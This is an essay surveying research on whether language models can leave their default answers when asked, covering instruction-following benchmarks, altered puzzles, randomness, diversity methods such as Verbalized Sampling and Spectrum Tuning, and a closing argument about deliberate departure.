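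*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on instructions that contradict the habits taught by supervised fine-tuning. People who write example answers for this training usually follow an ideal template, with correct facts, tidy formatting and well-commented code, so the researchers wrote instructions that demand the opposite. The test has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. Other models grade the answers, and the researchers report that these grades were 98% accurate against human grades.

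The table gives an example of each type and some of the English scores, out of 100. The model o3, at its high reasoning setting, came first overall. Qwen3-235B has one version that writes out its reasoning before it answers and one that doesn't.

| Type | Example | o3 | Qwen3-235B, thinking | Qwen3-235B, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | A sum with four options, all of them wrong | 57 | 6 | 35 |
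| Intentional flaws | Answer in three sentences, with one typo in the first, two in the second and three in the third | 88 | 57 | 36 |
| Code without comments | Write a database command with no comments | 83 | 80 | 85 |
| Unusual formatting | Give ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs | 68 | 58 | 22 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | Answer ten easy questions and get only five right | 79 | 58 | 22 |
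| Misleading familiarity | Two people run the full length of a 400-metre path at different speeds. How far does each run? | 71 | 40 | 47 |
| Changed instructions | Ask about gemstones, withdraw the questions, then ask how many sides a triangle has | 85 | 65 | 59 |
| Counterfactual answers | Answer from a passage in which H.G. Wells wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles* | 82 | 69 | 52 |
| Overall | | 76 | 54 | 40 |

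Overall English scores ranged from 30 to 76. Models that follow ordinary instructions well did not always do well here. The non-thinking Qwen3-235B ranked fifth on IFEval, a standard test of following instructions, but fifteenth on this one.

Thinking models did better overall, and Qwen3-235B gained most from thinking where the prompt explicitly asked for something odd, such as typos or wrong answers. On question correction, however, the thinking versions of Qwen3-235B and the smaller Qwen3-30B scored far lower than their non-thinking versions, and DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3. All three gaps appeared in both languages. The question correction prompts don't state that the model may reject the options. Thinking may therefore help a model follow an explicit instruction but hurt when it has to recognize without being told that the usual kind of answer doesn't fit.

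Most of the models can sometimes give these answers despite their low scores. When Zhang, Lei and colleagues drew 32 answers to each question and kept the best, four of five models scored about 90 or more. This standard is lenient, though, because a model that obeyed each instruction only 7% of the time would succeed at least once in 32 independent attempts about 90% of the time.

Some of the failures also have little to do with habit. In the traffic-light version of the typo task, Claude Opus 4 made typos as requested, but put four in a sentence that should have had three. When told to avoid "bullet point format", gpt-oss-120b wrote a numbered list, which a literal reader might accept as compliant.

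*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) offers a way to separate lack of skill from failure to depart. It covers small models told to give something other than the standard answer, and it counts failures only on questions that the model can already answer:

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{correct under both instructions}}{\text{correct under the standard instruction}}$$

Suppose two models are told to avoid the correct answer on 100 questions, and each still gives it on 30 that it can normally answer. If one model can normally answer 40 of the questions and the other 90, their failure rates are 75% and 33%, even though their raw counts are the same.

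Another weakness of *Inverse IFEval* is that it tests habits drawn from training data in general, and a given model may not have all of them. *ReFormBench* (2026) corrects for this by first collecting each model's answer to the same question without any format rules, so the format to be changed is one the model actually uses. This fits the working definition of a deliberate departure much better.

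### Familiar problems with one condition changed

Habits of reasoning can be as hard to suppress as habits of format. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known problems so that the familiar solution no longer applied. Their set contains 84 maths problems and 80 puzzles, with the puzzles built on ten basic ideas.

One puzzle is based on Fibonacci's rabbits. In the familiar version, a newborn pair starts to breed after a month, and every breeding pair produces another pair each month. If $R_n$ is the number of pairs in month $n$, then

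$$R_n = R_{n-1} + R_{n-2}$$

The first term is the number of existing pairs, and the second is the number of newborn pairs, since every pair that existed two months earlier is now old enough to breed. The sequence runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and reaches 144 in the twelfth month. In the altered version, the original pair is "permanently infertile", so there are no births, the second term disappears, and $R_n = R_{n-1} = 1$ every month. A model without written reasoning got this right. A reasoning model identified the condition but treated its literal meaning as trivial, interpreted the infertility as temporary, and reverted to the Fibonacci sequence.

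Jang and colleagues describe three ways in which this happens:

- **Interpretation overload.** The model considers several readings of a plain statement and drifts between them.
- **Input distrust.** The model assumes a typo or a translation error. When a prompt said that a puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, for instance, a model treated the statement as a mistake and solved the Tower of Hanoi.
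- **Partial attention.** The model uses only some of the instructions, typically the later or more striking ones.

To separate misreading from failure to apply a condition, they had GPT-4o-mini check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response reflected the altered problem. They then calculated accuracy among only the responses that passed. These are the results for the puzzles:

| Model | Understood the condition, without reasoning | Same, with reasoning | Correct if understood, without reasoning | Same, with reasoning |
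|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84% | 96% | 74% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86% | 97% | 74% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 80% | 97% | 66% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% | 80% | 80% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 94% | 70% | 69% |

With reasoning, the two Qwen models understood the condition more often but solved the puzzle about half as often. Reasoning made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it doesn't always have this effect.

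The maths results support the same conclusion, but they are less reliable because three of the six altered problems printed as examples are faulty. The printed puzzles have no comparable faults. One reference answer to a maths problem includes $x=-1$, which would make a denominator zero. Errors like this could penalize careful reasoning, since a hasty solver would match the wrong answer. Another reference answer gives 1/36 as the smallest possible value of an expression that can be as small as 1/84. A third problem asks for a minimum that doesn't exist, because one variable can get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it.

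Cutting the reasoning short improved accuracy on the altered problems but reduced it more on the originals. When the researchers made Qwen3-32B answer after about 2,000 tokens, its accuracy on altered problems from AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 33% to 54% among responses that had understood the condition, while its accuracy on the original problems fell from 75% to 31% by the same measure. Telling the model that the problem contained no typos and that it should follow the instructions raised accuracy on the altered problems only to between 38% and 45%, depending on the wording. However, o4-mini did better on the altered problems at its medium and high reasoning settings than at its low one, so the direction the reasoning takes seems to matter more than its length.

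The text of the reasoning supports this. Jang and colleagues used embeddings to measure what share of its paragraphs were closer to the original problem's solution than to the altered problem's. Accuracy hardly changed as this share rose to about 40%, but dropped sharply beyond that. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, the original solution took up more of the reasoning as the response went on.

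Some newer models still have this problem. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares riddles with look-alike questions that contain no trick. Models got 84.9% of the riddles right but only 50.7% of the look-alikes, and they looked for a clever solution in about half of the look-alikes. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to plain reasoning on most look-alikes, while every other model kept looking for a trick in more than a third. Memory accounts for part of the gap, since the models that could recite more of the riddles also solved more of them.

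*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports a related weakness with famous probability puzzles. Models solved most of the puzzles almost perfectly in their usual wording, but accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when the puzzles were reworded without changing the mathematics. Models running without written reasoning, such as GLM 5 and Grok 4, did worst. Reasoning can thus help a model handle unfamiliar wording, though it can also lead the model back to a familiar solution that no longer applies.

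### An instruction against a repeated pattern

The strength of a trained habit is hard to adjust, so Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, created a habit inside the conversation instead. A user tells the model, for example, to answer every question with "USA". The researchers insert up to 50 questions with prewritten replies that all say "EU", as though the model had already disobeyed. They then ask one more question and let the model generate the reply.

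The study tested 13 models on five instructions that called for a fixed phrase and eight that called for a longer response, such as translating each question into Russian after a series of French translations. Averaged over all conversation lengths, the models followed the instruction 27% of the time for fixed phrases and 43% for longer responses. The rates for fixed phrases ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. Nearly all the models still usually followed the instruction after one inserted reply, but only six of the 13 did so more than half the time after three.

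In a few models, trained preferences made the instruction even harder to follow. Claude Opus 4.6 followed it 87% of the time when it agreed with the model's training, as with "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round", but only 6% of the time when the two sentences were swapped and the model had to say that it hated being helpful or that the earth was flat. The gap was 28 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 for GPT-5.2, but close to zero for most of the others.

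Longer responses differ from fixed phrases in two ways. They vary from turn to turn, and the model has to read the question to write them. To examine how each difference contributed to the effect of answer length, Camassa and Shiller gave three models two more tasks. In one, the model read each question and classified it with a single word. In the other, it ignored the question and wrote a few sentences on a set topic, such as animals.

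| Task | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| One-word classification | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Free text on a set topic (two versions) | 40%, 42% | 79%, 94% | 51%, 73% |
| Longer responses to the question | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5.2 obeyed more often when the text was varied, and reading the question hardly mattered. This is probably because a network can continue a run of identical words by copying, but has no single word to copy after a series of different paragraphs. Llama 3.3 70B, however, obeyed least often when it wrote free text, so the explanation doesn't hold for every model.

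This is consistent with the earlier finding from NoveltyBench that models gave more varied answers when they could see their previous ones. Every earlier turn in that experiment showed the model giving something new, so the pattern supported the instruction. The same sensitivity to patterns in the context is useful when users supply examples on purpose, and researchers call it in-context steerability.

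Written reasoning raised the rate for fixed phrases from 2% to 68% in Hermes 4 70B, and from at most 17% to 64% in GPT-5.2. In OLMo 3.1 32B, preference optimization raised the rate for longer responses from 4% to 22%, and the reinforcement learning that followed added nothing. Although preference optimization takes away some of a model's variety, it can therefore also make the model better at following instructions to do something different.

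Following the pattern may not always be a failure. The imaginary user keeps asking questions and never objects to the replies, so a reasonable person might conclude that the user has changed their mind. Camassa and Shiller tested this by telling six models in advance that some replies would be scripted. Five of the six then obeyed more often, with Gemma 3 12B rising from 14% to 54%, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% to 52%. The average gain was 8 points, which could easily be chance.

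### Predicting which would win

In a further test, the models had to predict, just before the last question, whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. They were right 83.5% of the time, only about 10 percentage points better than always predicting the pattern, which they followed in about 73% of these trials.

The models also underestimated how often they would obey, predicting 14% on average when the actual rate was 27%. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 14% and obeyed in 93% of trials. A model that judged itself by the conversation alone would make this mistake, since every inserted reply shows the assistant following the pattern. This fits the evidence from other self-prediction experiments that models rely heavily on information available to any outsider. The error is in the opposite direction from the one Blandfort and Pawar found, though, where models described themselves too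 favourably.

Claude Opus 4.6 predicted its own behavior correctly in 82% of trials. It obeyed the instruction in 58%, so always making the same prediction would have been right at most 58% of the time. But the prediction stayed in the conversation, so a model could then act to match it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always predicted that it would follow the pattern, and its rate of obedience fell from 41% without a prediction to 14% with one. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to 33%, perhaps because the question reminded the model of the instruction. High accuracy in this experiment is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge about habits.

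### Writing in an invented language

If models simply found unusual text hard to write, writing in an invented language should be among the hardest requests. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described such languages to GPT-4o, OLMo 2 32B, Qwen3-32B and the base version of Llama 3 70B, without giving any sample text.

In the simplest task, the researchers gave each model a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, described them as the building blocks of a new language, and asked for a story of about 20 sentences in that language. The control prompt included the same list but asked for a story in ordinary English. Each model wrote 50 stories per task. After the researchers removed English commentary, the rare pairs made up a median of 57% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's invented language, 63% in Qwen3-32B's and 71% in OLMo's. With the control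 prompt, the medians were 0.2%, 2.1% and 0.6%.

The instruction to use the letters thus had a very large effect, while merely seeing them had little. The exception was the base version of Llama, where rare pairs made up only 0.04% of the text and results for the two prompts did not reliably differ. One would expect this if models learn to act on such instructions mainly in post-training, although Llama differs from the others in many other ways.

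A model could score well on this measure by stringing the listed pairs together without meaning anything. In a harder task with fixed answers, models translated sentences between invented systems with about 15 rules for vocabulary, tense and word order, and the best models sometimes produced a perfect translation. In a version where the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt and consisted mostly of numbers and punctuation, Qwen3-32B with thinking reached a median similarity to the correct answer of 0.65 out of a maximum of 1. GPT-4o came next with 0.06.

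Models can therefore write text that is very different from their usual output when a user describes it. This may be easier than the rabbit puzzle because an invented language has no well-known answer, whereas the altered puzzle is almost identical to a problem that is common in their training data. If so, the difficulty of a departure depends more on how strongly the prompt suggests the usual answer than on how strange the requested one is. A request for an unusual metaphor about time is hard in this way, because the word "time" still suggests a river.

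### Noticing without acting

A model that breaks an instruction may have overlooked it, or may have registered it and still followed the habit. The model's written reasoning sometimes shows which happened. One *Inverse IFEval* question gives the weight of a cup when full of water and after two-thirds of the water is gone, and asks for the weight of the empty cup. Claude Opus 4 correctly worked out 75 grams, noted that this wasn't among the options, and chose 45 grams as a reasonable middle value. Hermes 4 70B, told to say "USA" after a series of "EU" replies, reasoned that the earlier replies were mistakes and that it should now answer "USA", but it still answered "EU".

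The same gap exists in models from late 2026. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) includes cases in which Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 received engineering problems with contradictory conditions. In most of these cases, the models returned numbers that solve a repaired version of the problem, such as one that leaves out a conflicting gauge reading. These individual cases don't show how common the behaviour is, but they show that it still occurs in more capable models.

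Most of the evidence suggests that models notice an explicit instruction or condition but fail to act on it. When they reasoned, the Qwen models understood the altered condition in over 95% of the puzzles, yet they solved fewer than 40% of those they had understood. Overlooking better explains the failures on riddles without a trick, where the model has to notice the difference without being told to change its approach.

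Failing to act can have two causes. The reasoning model in the rabbit puzzle decided that the user couldn't have meant what they wrote, an error of judgement that a clearer prompt can sometimes prevent. Hermes 4 made the right decision but didn't carry it out, so a clearer prompt would probably not have helped. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that poor control over generation may limit current models more than lack of knowledge does, and the Hermes example fits that view. Reasoning such as "I should avoid the river" is therefore not enough to show that a model will avoid it.

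## Random choice, lists of candidates, and retraining

A model needs only one alternative to avoid its usual answer once. To avoid that answer across thousands of separate conversations without settling on a new default, it has to spread its choices over many alternatives, which is close to choosing at random. The software draws each token at random from the network's probabilities, but this helps only if the network spreads those probabilities over several good answers.

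### Numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked the Llama 3.1 base model and four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, for a random whole number from 0 to 10. They collected 1,500 answers from each. The base models chose fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 7. The post-trained versions strongly preferred 7, and Meta's own version gave it most of the time. This fits earlier evidence that post-training often strengthens a leaning the base model already has. The larger models chose less evenly than the smaller ones.

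When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, the post-trained models covered the range much more evenly. Three of the four large ones even did better than the base model. But they did this by avoiding numbers they had already written, and their sequences most often had no repeats at all. The base model's sequences most often had three repeats, as truly random ones do. The probability that ten random draws from eleven numbers contain no repeat is only

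$$\frac{11\cdot 10\cdot 9\cdots 2}{11^{10}} \approx 0.0015$$

or about one in 650. The post-trained models were therefore still not choosing at random, though a user who wants ten different ideas would probably prefer what they did.

The models played rock paper scissors and a version of hide-and-seek against a program that could see their probabilities and always countered their most likely move, so a predictable model would tend to lose. The scores below, for the 70-billion-parameter models, are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

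| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly even choice | 0 | 71 |
| Base model | −15 | 51 |
| Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning only | −21 | 6 |
| Tülu 3, all stages | −34 | −34 |
| Meta's post-trained version | −50 | −38 |

West and Potts also had crowd workers compare four-line poems by the base model and two post-trained versions. The base model won all four contests for originality and none for pleasantness. Its winning poem about coffee describes what caffeine does to the brain, while the other models' poems focus on the aroma and the morning. Originality barely correlated with which poems people preferred (−0.08), so training on people's preferences would do little to encourage originality. But each contest included only five poems per model, and nobody asked the post-trained models for an unusual poem.

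### Matching a stated distribution

Those models date from 2024. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *UnpredictaBench*, a set of 448 tasks that each define a random process, such as the number of events in an hour when the average is 18. They sent each prompt 100 times and used a statistical test to compare the answers with 10,000 random draws from the true distribution. A model failed a task only if chance alone would be extremely unlikely to produce a difference that large (a p-value below 0.0001). An ordinary random number generator passed every task.

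In the standard setting, Nemotron 3 Super passed the most tasks (32.6%), followed by GPT-4o (23.9%). GPT-5.4 passed 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 4.7%. With just two answers per task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 98%. Its individual answers were plausible, and the problem was visible only over many requests.

Some of these failures have little to do with defaults, because a model may not have learned what the distribution looks like. Shuffling tests defaults more directly, since every order of a short list should be equally likely. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed all the shuffling tasks, while DeepSeek V3.2 and three small models passed 37%.

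The models answered without written reasoning in these tests. Turning on reasoning raised the pass rates of four models by between 0 and 3.5 percentage points. Qwen3.5-35B didn't improve, although it considered many different numbers before repeatedly settling on the same one. It passed 47% of the tasks in this comparison when scored on 20 numbers taken from its reasoning, and 17% when scored on 20 final answers.

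In Abaskohi and colleagues' figures, the base versions of three small models scored 1 to 9 points higher than the instruction-tuned versions, although they write that instruction tuning helped slightly.

Asking for ten values at a time helped much more than reasoning did. It raised Nemotron's pass rate from 35% to 52% and OLMo 3 7B's from 6% to 24%, though Llama 3.2 1B got slightly worse. As with West and Potts's sequences, the models may have matched the distributions better by deliberately covering the range rather than by choosing more randomly.

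Models may need a source of randomness more than an understanding of it. According to Abaskohi and colleagues, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models can turn a random seed from the prompt into a draw from a given distribution, but can't reliably make such a draw by themselves. For example, suppose a model should use the image of a thief 50% of the time, a weaver 30% and a sculptor 20%, and a program supplies the random number 0.62. The thief covers the numbers up to 0.5 and the weaver those from 0.5 to 0.8, so the model should use the weaver. Here the program's number determines the image. One of the prompts in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tells the model to draw the number as well, so a model that prefers certain numbers would also prefer certain images.

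### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Lists are also the basis of the best-known prompting method for variety, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Verbalized Sampling*. It works as follows:

1. The prompt asks for several answers, usually five, and for the probability of each.
2. The model writes all five in one reply, with a number beside each.
3. The user or a program picks one, either at random or according to the stated probabilities.
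4. To collect more answers, a program sends the prompt again in a new conversation.

The explanation assumes that a model almost always gives its most likely response. If a user keeps asking for a joke about coffee, the model will usually repeat the same joke. In Zhang and colleagues' example, it told one about a coffee that got mugged five times in a row. If the user asks for five jokes at once, the response is a list. Lists of jokes in the training text rarely contain the same joke five times, so even the most likely list is varied. Post-training may narrow the model's responses just as much in this case, but it narrows the choice of list rather than the choice of joke. Zhang and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities goes further, because the most likely response should then resemble the whole range of jokes the model learned before post-training.

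*Verbalized Sampling* reports results for models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The first three rows below show variety as the average distance between embeddings, in percent. The last three show people's ratings of how different two texts were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and measure | One answer | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
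| Poems, distance | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, distance | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, distance | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

In the paper's main result, the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one answer did. By the embedding measure, asking for a plain list without probabilities provided 59% to 89% of that gain. Human ratings showed a similar pattern for jokes, but for poems and stories the plain list hardly helped, and adding probabilities produced most of the gain. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones.

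In April 2026, Liu, Xu and colleagues reported a less favourable comparison in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*. They asked Llama 8B and GPT-4o to list all the answers they could, with or without a probability for each. The score is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the best possible total. For 50 answers to open-ended prompts, GPT-4o scored 11.0% with the plain request and 8.7% with probabilities, and Llama scored 10.0% and 9.2%. On simple questions with a fixed set of answers, adding probabilities raised Llama's score slightly, from 88.6% to 89.8%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 89.8% to 84.3%. The original wording of Verbalized Sampling did no better than the plain request in any of the four cases.

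This comparison covers only two models, neither recent, and its score includes quality as well as variety. Because both prompts ask for many answers, it tests only whether the probabilities help. Together, the two studies suggest that listing reliably helps, while the benefit of the probabilities depends on the task and the model.

Asking for a list of answers can make them more varied but worse. Liu and colleagues picked one of 18 open models at random for each prompt and collected 50 answers. Asking for all the answers at once instead of one at a time raised the number of distinct answers from 14 to 28, but lowered their average quality from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10. Answers further down a list tended to be worse. *Creative Priming*, a test from November 2026, found a similar trade-off for Verbalized Sampling with GPT-5.4. The judged quality of the model's answers was 85.2 with the method and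 89.7 without it.

Verbalized Sampling helps a model produce alternatives without requiring it to recognize its default. If a river is one of five metaphors and a program picks among them with equal probability, the river's share falls to one in five, even if the model can't identify the river as its usual choice. If the program instead follows the probabilities the model states, and the model gives the river 80%, the river remains the default. In both cases the random choice happens outside the model, as it does in speculative naming and in the version of the copies game in which models picked from their own lists.

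In one variant, the prompt asks only for answers with a probability below some limit, such as 0.1. Lower limits made Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers more varied. To follow the instruction, the model needs some idea of which answers are typical. But the model writes the probabilities itself, and they may not match how often it actually gives each answer. The weak results on self-prediction are a reason to doubt that they do.

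### Random words and interruptions

A program can also change the context instead of choosing among the answers. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, put an unrelated random word in front of requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors". They sent each of 100 requests 100 times, with a new word each time, and counted the distinct items across all the lists.

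| Model | Different items, plain request | With a random word |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 35 |
| Mistral Large | 21 | 26 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 31 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 18 |

These figures are medians. The effect was large only for the smallest model, and Agrawal and Goyal call the differences relatively small. Adding more words didn't clearly help. They report that meaningless strings of letters worked too, which would mean the model doesn't need to draw inspiration from the word. However, their figures for random strings are identical to those for random words, so one set may be a copying error.

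The variety here comes from the program, which gives the model a slightly different prompt each time. The model does nothing deliberate, because the request doesn't ask for anything unusual. If the program used the same random word every time, the model could settle into a new default for that prompt.

Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, found a clear case of this with base models. He gave them an opening sentence and made them continue it for 4,500 tokens without any task. The main model, Qwen3-30B, soon fell into repetition, such as writing "Highly recommended" for two thousand tokens. Claude Opus 5 judged how surprising short stretches of the text were, on a scale from 0 to 10:

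| Intervention | Surprise |
|---|---|
| None | 0.45 |
| Penalty for repeating recent words | 1.60 |
| Penalty, plus a paragraph break every 300 tokens | 1.47 |
| Penalty, plus "And so, as before," every 300 tokens | 1.08 |
| Penalty, plus a sentence that changes the subject every 300 tokens | 2.90 |
| The same, with the earlier text removed except for the opening sentence | 3.75 |

The effect therefore came from the new subject rather than the pause. But the program rotated through the same four sentences, such as "That night she dreamed of something else entirely:". The model learned the rotation and often copied what it had written after the same sentence the last time. With interruptions every 150 or 300 tokens, 65–80% of the stretches after an interruption were mostly copies. The judge could see only the previous 600 tokens, so it often mistook a copy for a surprising turn. When Ono Filho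 counted only fresh text, the interruptions still raised surprise by about 1.2 points, but most of the apparent gain in connections between ideas disappeared.

The benefit was also limited to short passages, and none of the interventions produced a text that developed as a whole. When the models wrote strategies for packing items into containers, interruptions led to three to four times as many different valid strategies, but the best strategy was no better than the best one written without interruptions.

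Before he tried interruptions, Ono Filho tested whether strange prompts or less likely words could produce novelty. Making prompts improbable, unlike anything a person would write, brought no benefit. A sampling method that favoured unlikely words roughly doubled the share of four-word sequences absent from the training data, but made no detectable difference to the ideas. These results are compatible with those of Agrawal and Goyal, who measured variety over many requests, because a prompt that changes each time can lead to varied answers even if none is especially novel.

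### Training on many valid answers

Retraining can make the model itself spread its choices. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) proposed one way to do this in *Spectrum Tuning*. They also tested in-context steerability, a model's ability to let new information in the prompt override its expectations. For example, a model might have to predict a person's next survey answer from several earlier ones. General knowledge of surveys isn't enough, because the person may be unusual. In-context steerability differs from using examples to bring out a skill the model already has, such as translation.

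The study compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. On tasks that require steerability, post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On general tests of ability with the same kind of prompt, it lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8. Ordinary post-training thus seems to harm steerability in particular, perhaps because it gives models expectations that are too strong for a few examples to override.

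Post-training may teach models to rely more on instructions and less on examples. That would explain both this result and Camassa and Shiller's seemingly conflicting finding that preference optimization helped a model obey an instruction despite a run of contrary replies.

Spectrum Tuning starts from the base model and uses data from more than 40 sources, including opinions, poems and random numbers. Each training text describes a task and then gives many outputs from the same source in random order. The model learns only from its errors in predicting the outputs. When it predicts the first output, it has seen only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the valid answers in the right proportions. It can improve its later predictions by adjusting to the outputs it has already seen.

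Sorensen and colleagues tested the result on 22 tasks with many valid answers that a program could check. They drew 100 answers to each and counted the ones that were both valid and different. These are averages for the three families:

| Version of the model | Description only | Description and three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Ordinary post-training | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 49.2 |

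The base models could produce many valid answers but needed examples of the task. The ordinary post-trained models could work from a description but kept giving the same answers. Models retrained with Spectrum Tuning could work from a description and give varied answers, but they generally did worse than ordinary post-trained models on standard benchmarks and often missed specific requirements such as "in five words".

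The retrained model produces the range of answers itself, without an outside program. But it does this whether or not the user wants something different, so the variety isn't a departure under the working definition. Retraining also weakens the default, which leaves less to depart from. Steerability is more relevant to requests, because if a prompt can override a model's expectations, the model should also be better able to withhold a habitual answer. Sorensen and colleagues didn't test this with requests to avoid a default.

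### Keeping the base model's range of ideas

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent the loss of variety during training. They first measured variety in stories by Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of several sizes, using features such as the setting, the genre and the main character's name. Variety increased with model size in base models but decreased in post-trained ones. Asking post-trained models for several stories in one conversation increased variety, but not to the level of the base models.

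Their explanation is that post-training examples teach two things at once: which idea to choose and how to write it up well. If $x$ is the prompt, $z$ the idea and $y$ the finished text, then

$$P(y\mid x) = \sum_z R(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z)$$

where $R$ is the probability of choosing an idea and $Q$ is the probability of a text given that idea. Suppose a base model would choose a river for 40% of its metaphors about time, and the post-training examples use one 90% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning improves the writing, $Q$, but it also pushes the river's share in $R$ towards 90%. Annotation-anchored training tries to change only $Q$:

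1. During pretraining, each document begins with short notes on its content, such as its topic, the main action and the people in it. The model learns to write the notes and then the document.
2. During post-training, similar notes stand between the request and the example answer. The model learns from its errors on the answer but not from its errors on the notes, so the examples don't directly change which ideas it chooses.
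3. When someone uses the model, it first writes its own notes and then an answer that follows them.

With this method, models lost up to six times less variety than with ordinary fine-tuning. In story writing, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap to the base model. But developers have to add the notes during pretraining, so they can't simply apply the method to a finished model.

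A similar division is possible without retraining. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes a plan at temperature 1.2, then carries it out in a second call at the normal temperature. But the plans come from the post-trained model, which may already favour a few ideas. When Springer and colleagues had post-trained models brainstorm before writing, their stories were still clearly less varied than those of the base models.

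Annotation-anchored training preserves the alternatives available to the model and makes it choose one before it starts to write. As with Spectrum Tuning, the answers vary without a request. Some newer methods are meant to give more control. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to vary its answers according to a special token in the input, so whoever sets the token can influence which kind of answer appears. *PRISM* (2026) also adds a way to control how varied the samples are, and notes that existing methods rarely let users steer a model towards variety on demand.

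## Whether such a departure is deliberate

Models can sometimes leave their defaults on request, most reliably when the user names the answer to avoid. A skeptic can accept all of this evidence and still deny that a model ever departs from its default deliberately. The argument goes like this:

1. The network's weights and the prompt determine the probability of every answer, and the software draws an answer from those probabilities.
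2. A request for something different is part of the prompt.
3. So an unusual answer to such a request is only the default for that longer prompt.

On this view, a model asked for an unusual metaphor about time compares it to a thief in the same way that it compares time to a river when asked simply for a metaphor.

### Testing the premises

The claim about weights and prompts is true of a network on its own, once someone has fixed the sampling settings. It isn't quite true of larger systems. In speculative naming, for example, a program outside the model counted the names it had already used, so the same prompt could lead to different names later in the run. The claim also leaves open how the network arrives at its probabilities. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of answer $y$ to the plain prompt $x$ with the request $r$ is

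$$P(y\mid x,r)=\sum_c P(c\mid x,r)\,P(y\mid x,r,c)$$

where $c$ runs over all the reasoning the model might write. The weights and the prompt still determine the total. But some of that reasoning may draft a metaphor with a river, note that rivers are the usual choice, and look for something else. A fixed distribution therefore doesn't rule out a process that looks a lot like deliberation.

The request is part of the prompt, but what it requires can depend on the model. "Name a durian" requires the same thing of every model, whereas "Avoid your usual fruit" requires Claude Fable 5 to avoid mango and most other models to avoid apple.

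The word "only" makes the conclusion wrong. Imagine two models that both name mango by default and durian when asked for something different. One has learned to associate "different fruit" with durian. The other identifies mango as its default and gives a different answer. If further training makes durian the default for both, the first model still says durian when asked for something different, while the second switches to another fruit. Calling durian the default response to the longer prompt, which asks for something different, fits both models before the retraining and so doesn't capture this difference.

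The skeptic may still be right about many cases. When Parikh asked for an unusual fruit, most of the answers were durian or rambutan, which looks much more like the first model than the second. We therefore need to test case by case whether a departure is just a stock response.

### Would the argument also apply to people?

An answer can be the default for one prompt and a departure from the default for another. Someone might usually take the stairs but take the lift whenever a certain friend asks. Taking the lift is still a departure from their habit, even though they say yes to the friend every time.

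The argument would also rule out deliberate departures by people. A person's answer depends on the state of their brain and on what they have just heard, including any request to answer differently. The skeptic must either accept that nobody ever departs from a habit deliberately, in which case the argument isn't specific to language models, or identify a relevant difference between people and models.

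*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, an undated, anonymous manuscript under peer review, builds on Descartes, who thought that no machine could arrange words to suit whatever anyone said to it, and on the linguist Noam Chomsky. It distinguishes productivity, the ability to form new structures from a system of rules, from creativity, the ability to use language in ways that fit a situation without being tied to any identifiable stimulus. People are inclined but not compelled to speak, whereas a model produces an output whenever it receives an input and, according to the manuscript, never without one. Even OpenAI's disproof of a famous geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős counts as productive but not creative in this sense.

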